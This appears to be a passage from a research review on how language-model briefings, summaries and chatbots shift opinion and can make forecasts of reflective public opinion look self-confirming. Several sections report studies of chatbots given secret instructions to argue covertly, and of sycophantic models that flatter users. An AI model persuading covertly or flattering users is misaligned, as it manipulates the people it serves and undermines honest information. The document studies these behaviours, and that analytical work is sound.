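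An instruction to be truthful doesn't guarantee balance either. Nature Asia (2025) quotes two political scientists, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, as saying that the election chatbots spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". They suggest that imbalances in the models' information could be responsible. A model that writes a briefing on congestion charges could have the same problem if its training data included much more about successful charges than about failed ones.

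*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The topics were a $15 federal minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The models outperformed campaign advertisements. On tuition, a conversation raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video by a human advocate. But the instruction to use information, copied from Hackenburg and colleagues, gave no overall advantage, which complicates the earlier finding about facts. The table shows how many percentage points each model in the second experiment moved people with and without the instruction.

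| Model | Plain instruction to persuade | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

These estimates have standard errors of two to five points, so the gains for Claude and Grok could be due to chance. The drop for GPT-5 is more convincing because GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in the first experiment. Chen and colleagues suspect that the effect of the instruction depends on the model. They also question Lin and colleagues' evidence that facts matter, which came from forbidding a model to use facts. That restriction may have made the model worse at conversation in general.

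However, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, again found that information helps to change attitudes. They had recent models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. Instructing the models to use information nearly tripled the change in attitudes toward the petition in the first experiment, but did not increase the number of people who signed. Different things seem to influence whether people say they support a petition and whether they sign it. Validation studies usually ask people what they support, and facts appear to change those answers.

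### Covert arguments and directed conversations

In all these experiments, researchers paid participants to talk about politics with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose the topics themselves. They built a chatbot platform running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks, and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

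- The control group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The covert group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening.
- The single-conversation group used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

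The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits easily into conversations about jobs and money. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the arguments, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups a daily economics story and suggested conversation topics, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

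The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person. It includes a smaller experiment from the four-week introductory period, in which the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. Some got a chatbot instructed to present social media favorably, and others got one instructed to cover the pros and cons.

| Comparison | Effect |
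|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments, whole group | 0.034 |
| Eight weeks of covert arguments, estimate for people who received at least one because of their group | 0.068 |
| One directed conversation favoring social media, compared with a balanced one | 0.168 |
| One openly persuasive conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

On a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the single conversation would have moved 21% of people to the chatbot's side. Eight weeks of covert arguments would have moved about 1%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

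Lack of exposure explains only part of this gap, because the effect was small even among people who received the arguments. Participants whose earlier chats had offered more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more. The covert arguments were short. In a typical conversation that included one, the sentences mentioning basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect may also have faded quickly. It was larger among people whose chats had offered an opening within a day of the final survey than among those with an opening in the last week, although people weren't randomly assigned to these groups.

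The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased or say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company might do better by training a model to persuade covertly instead of just instructing it to. But opinions on most political issues are probably harder to change than opinions on basic income.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because people rarely have persuasive conversations in everyday life. That reason doesn't apply to a validation study, whose organizers pay people to read about one topic, give them a text that stays on it, and ask for their views soon afterwards. In these respects the study resembles the single conversation, so a developer can't cite the 0.034 figure as evidence that a briefing has little influence.

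A briefing author's instructions are different, however, and the social media experiment is a better guide to the effect of slant. Everyone in it had a directed conversation about the same topic, and only the slant differed, which is close to comparing a slanted briefing with a balanced one. The slant was deliberate, and the same models produced both versions, so any bias common to both would not show up in the difference. Still, 0.168 standard deviations is a sizable effect for a single conversation.

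### How long the changes last

Several of these experiments surveyed people again later.

| Experiment | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Over 1 month | About a third |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 3 weeks | 60% |

An organizer might therefore consider waiting a month before asking for people's final views. In the congestion-charge example, support rose from 45% to 67%, with 10 points of the rise due to good information and 12 due to slant. If 40% of both effects remained after a month, support would be about 54%. That happens to be close to the correct answer of 55%, but only because the useful information would have faded along with the slant.

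A small experiment on moral judgments suggests that some changes in opinion may not fade. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong, mostly in their early twenties, rate the immorality of situations such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Participants discussed four situations with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and had neutral chats about four others. The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 on the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below 5. The 47 people who returned after two weeks had lowered their high ratings from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the chats, and to 6.8 by the follow-up. The 26 who also had low ratings raised them from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings barely changed after the neutral chats.

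These numbers are hard to interpret because the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time anyway, since some of them were partly due to chance. The neutral chats don't fully control for this because their average combined high and low ratings, so movements in opposite directions could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out. Their claim that the effect grew over the two weeks is weaker, because the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. If the main result holds in a larger sample, it will matter for reflective endorsement, which often concerns values as well as policies.

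### Telling people what the model is trying to do

Warning people about a chatbot's aims can reduce its influence considerably. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 issues on which Hackenburg and colleagues had found fairly large effects. People who received no warning shifted by 12.6 points out of 100, and those who saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI shifted by 13.1. A third group shifted by 6.3 points after seeing the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal.

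The label alone probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew that they had talked to an AI. People who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. Suspicion of bias also seems to reduce a model's influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that when ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, it was less persuasive if they saw it as politically biased.

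An organizer can't easily use this to protect a validation study. Telling residents that a language model wrote their briefing would probably have no effect. A model instructed to inform has no persuasive goal to disclose, and telling residents what the model predicts they will conclude would reveal the sealed forecast. A warning could also make people discount good arguments along with bad ones, so a smaller shift in opinion isn't necessarily closer to what they would think after an independent briefing.

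### Models told to inform

The persuasion experiments show that text from a language model can shift opinion by 10 to 20 points within minutes. A shift in that range could hide a 12-point error. But a model designed to be balanced may not have an effect of the same size. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues analyzed, people's views changed less when the model's replies acknowledged uncertainty and tradeoffs. This was only a correlation, but it is relevant because a good briefing often acknowledges both.

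The direction of the effect in the persuasion experiments doesn't carry over to validation studies either. In the experiments, the researchers chose which side the model would take, whereas in a validation study the direction depends on the model's own beliefs. To measure the effect of those beliefs, researchers would have to record a model's forecast, let the model inform people without telling it to persuade them, and see whether they moved toward the forecast. None of these experiments did so.

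Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared decisions people made after talking to an ordinary chatbot with decisions made without one. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, or whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot that had no instructions to persuade them, and others decided without a chat. Talking to the chatbot brought people who were leaning in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together.

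A model can change people's answers substantially even when persuasion isn't the goal. The chatbot also made answers 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on questions that had a correct answer, so a large change after a model's briefing is not by itself evidence of slant. But it does mean that organizers can't assume the model is a neutral part of the study. By bringing people's answers closer together, the chatbot could also improve a predictor's score even if it favored neither side.

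Language models may have less effect on firmly held political opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann mention an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models had no effect on people's attitudes toward four highly polarized issues. Opinions might drift much less in a validation study on abortion than in one on congestion charges, which most people have thought about less.

### How flattery can confirm a forecast of no change

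*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. It can make a forecast of people's opinions look accurate by keeping those opinions from changing. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

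Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of sycophantic chatbots. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one designed not to be. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. People who talked to it rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more. One reason may be that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which Cheng and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis in an earlier version of the paper.

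Conlon and Schwardmann's results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues because the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared theirs with no chat at all. Their ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, yet it still drew people away from that leaning. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected the opposite. A chatbot can flatter people and still tell them things they didn't know. When Conlon and Schwardmann made theirs more sycophantic, people moved less toward the middle and ended up about as far apart as those who hadn't used a chatbot, which suggests that enough flattery can cancel out the effect of the information.

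Suppose a model predicts that reflection will leave support for the congestion charge at 45%, where it started, although an independent briefing would raise it to 55%. The residents discuss the charge with a chatbot that mostly gives supporters arguments for it and opponents arguments against it. Few of them change their minds, and support ends at 47%. The forecast appears to be off by only 2 points, but its true error is 10. The drift is 0.8, as in the original example, but this time opinion doesn't shift enough to make the organizers suspicious.

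Flattery also makes it harder for a good predictor to beat a forecast of no change. A rival model that correctly predicted 55% would miss the observed result by 8 points and look worse.

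## Briefings, summaries and group statements written by models

Whoever writes a briefing has to choose which facts to include, what to put first and how to word it. A model can influence readers through these choices even if it writes only true sentences and doesn't flatter them or argue for anything.

Suppose another city introduced a congestion charge five years ago, and researchers there found the following:

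- Traffic in the center fell by 20% in the first year, and after five years it was 10% below its old level.
- Buses became 8% faster.
- Shop sales stayed the same.
- Low-income drivers who pay the charge spend 3% of their income on it, compared with 0.5% for high-income drivers.
- Support among residents rose from 40% to 54%.

Here are two summaries of this evidence.

> **Summary A.** Five years on, traffic in the center is still 10% lower than before the charge, and buses are 8% faster. Shop sales have held steady. Support among residents has risen from 40% to 54%.

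> **Summary B.** The charge cut traffic by 20% at first, but half of that reduction disappeared within five years. Low-income drivers spend six times as large a share of their income on it as high-income drivers do. Even now, 46% of residents do not support it.

A fact-checker would pass both summaries. Summary A leaves out the burden on low-income drivers, and Summary B leaves out the buses and the shops. They also frame the same traffic and support figures in opposite ways. A writer could fix the omissions by including all five findings, but would still have to decide whether to put the faster buses or the low-income drivers first. If a model that forecasts 70% support writes something like Summary A, the summary could be enough to distort a validation study, whether or not it counts as manipulation.

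### How summaries change their sources

Models often change the tone of what they summarize. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model then classified each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's classification differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases. In 5.94% of cases, the summary matched the beginning of the source noticeably better than the middle.

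In one example, a reviewer was returning a tablet because it had too little storage, but still enjoyed it most of the time and found it fast, light and attractive. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept the complaints and dropped most of the praise. Everything in the summary was accurate, but the classification changed from neutral for the review to negative for the summary.

Asking for neutrality didn't help much. When the researchers told Llama 3 8B to be an unbiased summarizer, the rate of tone changes in news interviews fell only from 21.9% to 21.0%, and the share of product review summaries that overemphasized the beginning rose from 7% to 22.9%. All four models are old or small by current standards, so newer ones may do better, and some of the changes may be classifier errors.

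These changes hide a predictor's errors, and so make a validation study self-confirming, only when they tend to favor its forecast. In the news interviews, summaries presented negative sources as neutral at least as often as they presented neutral sources as negative. Changes in both directions make a study less reliable even when they don't favor the forecast.

A model can also misrepresent a collection of texts by favoring what they have in common. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that this is why AI summaries of Amazon reviews overrepresent fake ones. Fake reviews resemble each other more than genuine reviews do, so they contribute more of the common themes that end up in the summaries. Similarly, if residents borrow phrases from the same briefing, their written answers will sound alike, and a model's summary could make their view look more common than it is.

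### What readers conclude

Researchers at the University of California San Diego, where Alessa and colleagues work, later tested the effect on readers by giving 70 people either original product reviews or chatbot summaries of them. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, people said they would buy the product in 52% of cases after reading the original and 84% after reading the summary. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* attributes the difference to the positive framing that models introduce. But MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* reports that the researchers had looked for extreme cases, such as clearly negative reviews that became positive. The 32-point gap therefore reflects badly distorted summaries, and ordinary ones would probably have a much smaller effect.

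An experiment on historical summaries is closer to a validation study than the persuasion experiments are, because it compares a model's ordinary writing with text by human authors. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) found in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* that a model's default summaries can shift readers' opinions. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, 1,912 people read about a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968, using either GPT-4o's default summaries or the Wikipedia entries. The effects were modest, though they might add up for people who often get information from chatbots. The experiment doesn't show whether readers moved toward what GPT-4o would have forecast.

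Framing can matter in conversation too. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defense spending with one of three chatbots. All three were meant to give the same facts, but one framed them to favor higher spending and another to favor lower spending. On an eight-point scale, support for spending rose by 0.18 with the chatbot that favored an increase and fell by 0.44 with the one that favored a cut. It also fell by 0.25 with the neutral chatbot, and the difference between the two declines was not statistically significant. The researchers told the two slanted chatbots to persuade people, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of framing. It does show that researchers can't simply treat a neutral chatbot as having no influence, because opinions may shift after talking to it too.

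### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is the clearest example of one system that both predicts endorsement and writes what people read. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind to write statements that a divided group can accept (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail how it works. Groups of about five people spend 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

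1. **Opinions.** Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving their view and reasons.
2. **Drafting.** A language model uses these paragraphs to write a batch of candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. **Prediction.** A second model, the *personalized reward model*, predicts from each person's paragraph how much they would agree with each candidate. The system turns these scores into a predicted ranking for each person.
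4. **Selection.** The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and combines them by the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting. People see only the top few candidates.
5. **Real votes.** People rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. **Revision.** Each person writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts, predicts and selects again using the critiques, and people rank the revised statements.
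7. **Final choice.** People choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The developers trained the reward model on participants' rankings and the drafting model on statements that participants had rated highly. When they removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to high endorsement. This means that much of the system's success came from predicting which statements people would approve of and showing them those statements. However, the evidence is mixed. Revel and Pénigaud note that in a similar system, Generative Social Choice, people liked statements that a language model wrote from a plain instruction about as much as those from the full method.

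The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator, who would earn a large bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

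Opinions also moved. The researchers measured *group agreement*, the gap between the percentages of people on each side of a question, so an 80–20 split scores 60. Group agreement rose by about eight points in the three main samples, which included 1,692 people. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in one of those samples. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and reported no change in 60.3%. But in 66.6% of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the paragraph they had written.

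The people behind that last figure had just spent 15 minutes reading, ranking and criticizing the machine's statements. The figure therefore doesn't show that the statements matched what two-thirds of people would have concluded on their own, though a developer could easily read it that way. The reward model's predicted rankings are easier to test because they concern people's reactions to particular texts. If people rank four statements in the order the model predicted, the prediction was correct, even though the system also wrote the statements.

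### What the controls rule out

Tessler and colleagues tested several other explanations for their results.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer revised statements because they put effort into the critiques | 245 people wrote critiques, then ranked statements from a version that had received them and a version that hadn't | They preferred the statements that used the critiques |
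| Reading other people's opinions is enough to bring a group together | 372 people rated each other's opinions and saw no group statements | Group agreement did not change |
| People move toward the majority because more of the statements favor it | The researchers compared groups whose statements leaned toward the majority to different degrees | No relationship with movement toward the majority |
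| A slant in the model shifts opinion | They made a similar comparison in a virtual citizens' assembly | No statistically significant relationship |

The second control shows that the group statements had an effect that reading raw opinions did not. That effect may come from mediation in general rather than from language models in particular, because opinions converged by a similar amount in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

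The last control is the most relevant to self-confirming validation, but also the weakest. In the virtual assembly, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. On five questions, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. The researchers scored where each statement fell between "agree" and "disagree", then checked whether groups with more statements on the "agree" side moved further towards "agree".

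This comparison can detect a slant only if it varies between groups. If the model's statements leaned toward easier asylum by the same amount in every group, they might move all the groups without creating a difference the test could detect. The scores also measure each statement's position, so they could miss the kind of difference that separates Summary A from Summary B. The estimated relationship was also positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The assembly had no groups with human-written statements for comparison, so its shifts could reflect good deliberation, a slant common to all the statements, or both.

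The machine can't check facts, and the assembly left out the expert testimony that such events usually include. The assembly's results are therefore weak evidence about informed opinion, even if the statements were fair.

### Criticism and practical use

Later work has mostly debated what the machine should aim for. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* treats the voting rule as an advantage because designers can openly adjust how much weight minorities get. In the original experiments, minority opinions had a weight of about 29% in the first statements, in proportion to the minority's size, and 36% in the revised ones. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes two objections. Volpe argues that Habermas never meant consensus to be the goal of deliberation, so optimizing for it may defeat the purpose. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the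 target and the voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for. A system trained to find disagreements could leave the same people with a different impression of what their group thinks.

*Habermolt* (2026) goes further by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This addresses a limit of the Habermas Machine, which still requires people to read, write and come back for each round. But if people no longer do the reflecting, the result can't validate a prediction of what they would think after reflecting.

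Revel and Pénigaud describe a related tool, Remesh, which the United Nations already uses in peacebuilding. Participants write opinions and vote on some of each other's, and the software predicts the missing votes with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80%. It then selects opinions with support across different demographic groups. In a recent version, a language model turns these into new statements, which experts review before participants vote on them. Participants can reject a bad statement in this final vote, but they can't vote for one that the software filtered out earlier based on predicted votes.

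### Questions that guide reflection

One way to limit a model's influence is to have it ask questions and leave the answers to people. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this with 1,173 Americans. Everyone read a short factual text on one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. For the next seven minutes, they did one of three things:

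- **AI reflection.** They talked to a chatbot based on Google's Gemma 4, which had instructions to stay neutral and help them examine their views.
- **Static reflection.** They wrote answers to three fixed questions about their view, what they knew or were assuming, and how an opponent might argue.
- **No reflection.** They watched an unrelated video.

They then discussed the policy in groups of three, with no AI involved.

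| | AI reflection | Static reflection | No reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change by the end, on a seven-point scale | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The chatbot seems to have sped up opinion changes that discussion would have produced anyway. By the end, opinions in the three groups had changed by similar amounts and in the same direction on average, which is fairly good evidence that the chatbot didn't strongly steer people on these policies. But an organizer who surveyed people right after the chatbot conversation would have recorded more opinion change than one who used the written questions.

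The chatbot also affected what people thought about and looked up. Everyone in the static group had to write down what they didn't know, and 41.7% admitted a gap. The chatbot determined when to raise the subject, and only 21.5% of its users admitted one. Chatbot users were significantly more likely to look for outside information, because the chatbot told people who asked factual questions to search for the answers themselves and could suggest what to search for. The model can therefore influence which facts people find, even though it doesn't supply them.

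Li and colleagues also found that AI reflection led to better group discussions, with a small to moderate effect compared with either alternative. The weakness is that Gemma 4 both guided the reflection and scored the discussions. Its group scores correlated well with those of a second Google model (0.88), and its scores for 108 messages correlated reasonably well with human ratings (0.70). A large scoring error is therefore unlikely, but the scores could still be slightly biased toward the style of argument Gemma had encouraged.

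Participants may not notice this kind of guidance. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 people aged 18 to 24 who used an AI system to understand two bills about AI. The system answered questions, cited the relevant passages and suggested what to ask next. Participants generally felt their final judgments were their own. One said the AI had helped gather information but "I was the one who was making my own thoughts".

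The suggested questions still influenced what participants considered. One participant followed a suggestion about a rule that let companies keep certain data for 60 days, noticed that the bill didn't require deletion afterwards, and later proposed clarifying this. This was a good point, and the participant might not have thought of it without the suggestion. Citations made participants trust the answers more, but few citations were opened. One participant praised them as a way to cross-check sources but admitted to not checking any.

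The study was small and had no comparison group without AI, so it can't measure how much the suggestions changed people's conclusions. But it suggests that organizers can't detect a briefing's influence by asking participants whether they made up their own minds. Someone can carefully weigh every consideration in a briefing and still not know which ones the system left out.

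## Why similar models and AI-exposed participants are not independent evidence

Using another company's model to write the briefing may not make the test independent of the predictor, because the two models may have learned much the same things about congestion charges. Companies train their models on many of the same web pages, books and news reports. Some also train new models on the outputs of existing ones, which can pass on the older models' tendencies. Companies also tune their models in similar ways, by rewarding the answers that raters prefer.

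### How alike the models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Company names also don't reliably show which models will make similar mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

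In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Choosing models from different families helps a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) read models' verdicts on factual claims from their internal activity, and found that choosing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26.

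Open-ended writing is closer to a briefing, but the evidence about it is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give strikingly similar answers, and used their metaphors about time as its main example. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objected that nobody had collected human answers to the same prompts. When Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues asked 15 models for 50 metaphors each for that paper, 80.5% of the answers still compared time to a river, but people might choose rivers nearly as often.

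In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) come closest to measuring a briefing's slant. They asked eight models neutral questions on 28 contested topics, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?", and checked the answers against a list of arguments for each side. On social questions, every model covered more of the libertarian arguments, kept them more often when it had to be brief, and gave them more space. On economic questions, the models favored left-wing arguments in the same ways, except that Grok 4 did not favor them in which arguments it covered. The size of the lean varied. Answers to economic questions opened with a left-wing argument 57% of the time, slightly more than the 53% of listed arguments that were left-wing.

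Models don't agree about everything. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models all leaned the same way on only 8 of 24 issues. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left, while Grok's slight lean to the right was not statistically significant. A model's general political lean also doesn't determine its position on a congestion charge, which restricts drivers but also pays for buses.

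*The Hidden Bias* (2025) suggests that models lean left because they learn from similar text, though tuning may matter too. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ. When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to Democrats' on 70 to 77% of questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14 and 43%. The lean therefore isn't fixed, but all six models shifted in the same direction. If an organizer's instructions hint at the organizer's politics, a second model may adapt its answers to those politics just as the first did.

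### What a second model adds

In the congestion-charge example, the predictor's briefing raised support by 12 points, from 55% to 67%. If models' slants average zero across many topics and are about equally large, the best guess for a second model's slant on this topic is 12 points times the correlation between the two models' slants. The table shows what would happen if the city tested the 70% forecast with the second model's briefing.

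| Correlation (ρ) | Expected support | Apparent error | Independent briefings that the two are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 15 points | 2 |
| 0.26 | 58.1% | 11.9 points | 1.6 |
| 0.39 | 59.7% | 10.3 points | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 64.6% | 5.4 points | 1.1 |
| 1 | 67% | 3 points | 1 |

The last column uses the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), which Kohli applied to the nine models. It gives the number of independent sources whose average would be as reliable as the average of k sources with correlation ρ. For nine models with a correlation of 0.39, this number is 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

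These correlations come from tasks with right and wrong answers, so the correlation between models' slants in briefings could be higher or lower. Six models did influence opinion in similar ways in DeliberationBench, a comparison of chatbots with deliberative polls. The formula also leaves out any slant that all models share on every topic. If every model's briefings favored government action by 8 points, the average of a thousand briefings would still favor it by 8 points.

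A second model is more useful when it disagrees with the predictor. If the second model's briefing led to 56% support and the predictor's led to 67%, the organizers would know that at least one briefing was slanted. If both led to 67%, the models could both be fair or could share a slant.

### Contamination and noise

Human writers can avoid a model's slant, but their readers may still have been exposed to models. *Contamination* is the exposure of a supposedly independent sample or source to the predictor or similar models. It usually pulls answers toward the forecast, which makes the predictor look more accurate. Careless or random answers instead pull a yes-or-no result toward 50% and weaken the match between predictions and individual people's answers.

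Suppose 55% of real residents support the charge after an independent briefing, but some completed surveys don't reflect anyone's opinion. Either a model filled them in and always supported the charge, or someone clicked at random.

| Share of false answers | Measured support, model answers | Measured support, random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 55% |
| 6% | 58% | 55% |
| 20% | 64% | 54% |
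| 41% | 73% | 53% |

If a model supplies 20% of the answers, the 70% forecast appears off by 6 points instead of 15. Random answers would make that forecast look slightly worse, but they would make a forecast of 50% look better. Unanimous model answers are an extreme assumption, but Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated respondents tend to make some opinions look nearly universal.

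### Chatbots and bots in the sample

Participants may ask a chatbot for help during the study, but this seems to be rare. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 submissions they made on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. ChatGPT contributed to answers in 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over three years, and 5% of the users accounted for 64% of these cases.

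The rate of AI use might be higher in a validation study than the one Sehgal and colleagues measured. They found more AI use in longer tasks, and they couldn't see conversations with chatbots other than ChatGPT. They also counted only cases where ChatGPT helped with an answer, so they might have missed a resident who asked it whether congestion charges hurt shops and then answered the survey alone.

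Organizers can look for copying and pasting as a possible sign of AI use. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used this and participants' own reports to detect suspected AI use in a five-minute survey with open questions. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Everyone on Prolific denied using AI, so self-reports alone would have flagged no one there. However, people also copy and paste for other reasons. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, a figure better read as an upper limit on AI use.

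Preventing AI use can replace AI-written responses with useless ones. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, they identified likely AI use in only 27.5% of responses, but 29.4% of responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

AI agents can also complete entire surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on people who took the survey in person. They kept the five that flagged many agents and almost no people. One of these tests asked for knowledge that few people have, and another hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read.

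| Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

These failures can change results. When asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, respondents who failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed.

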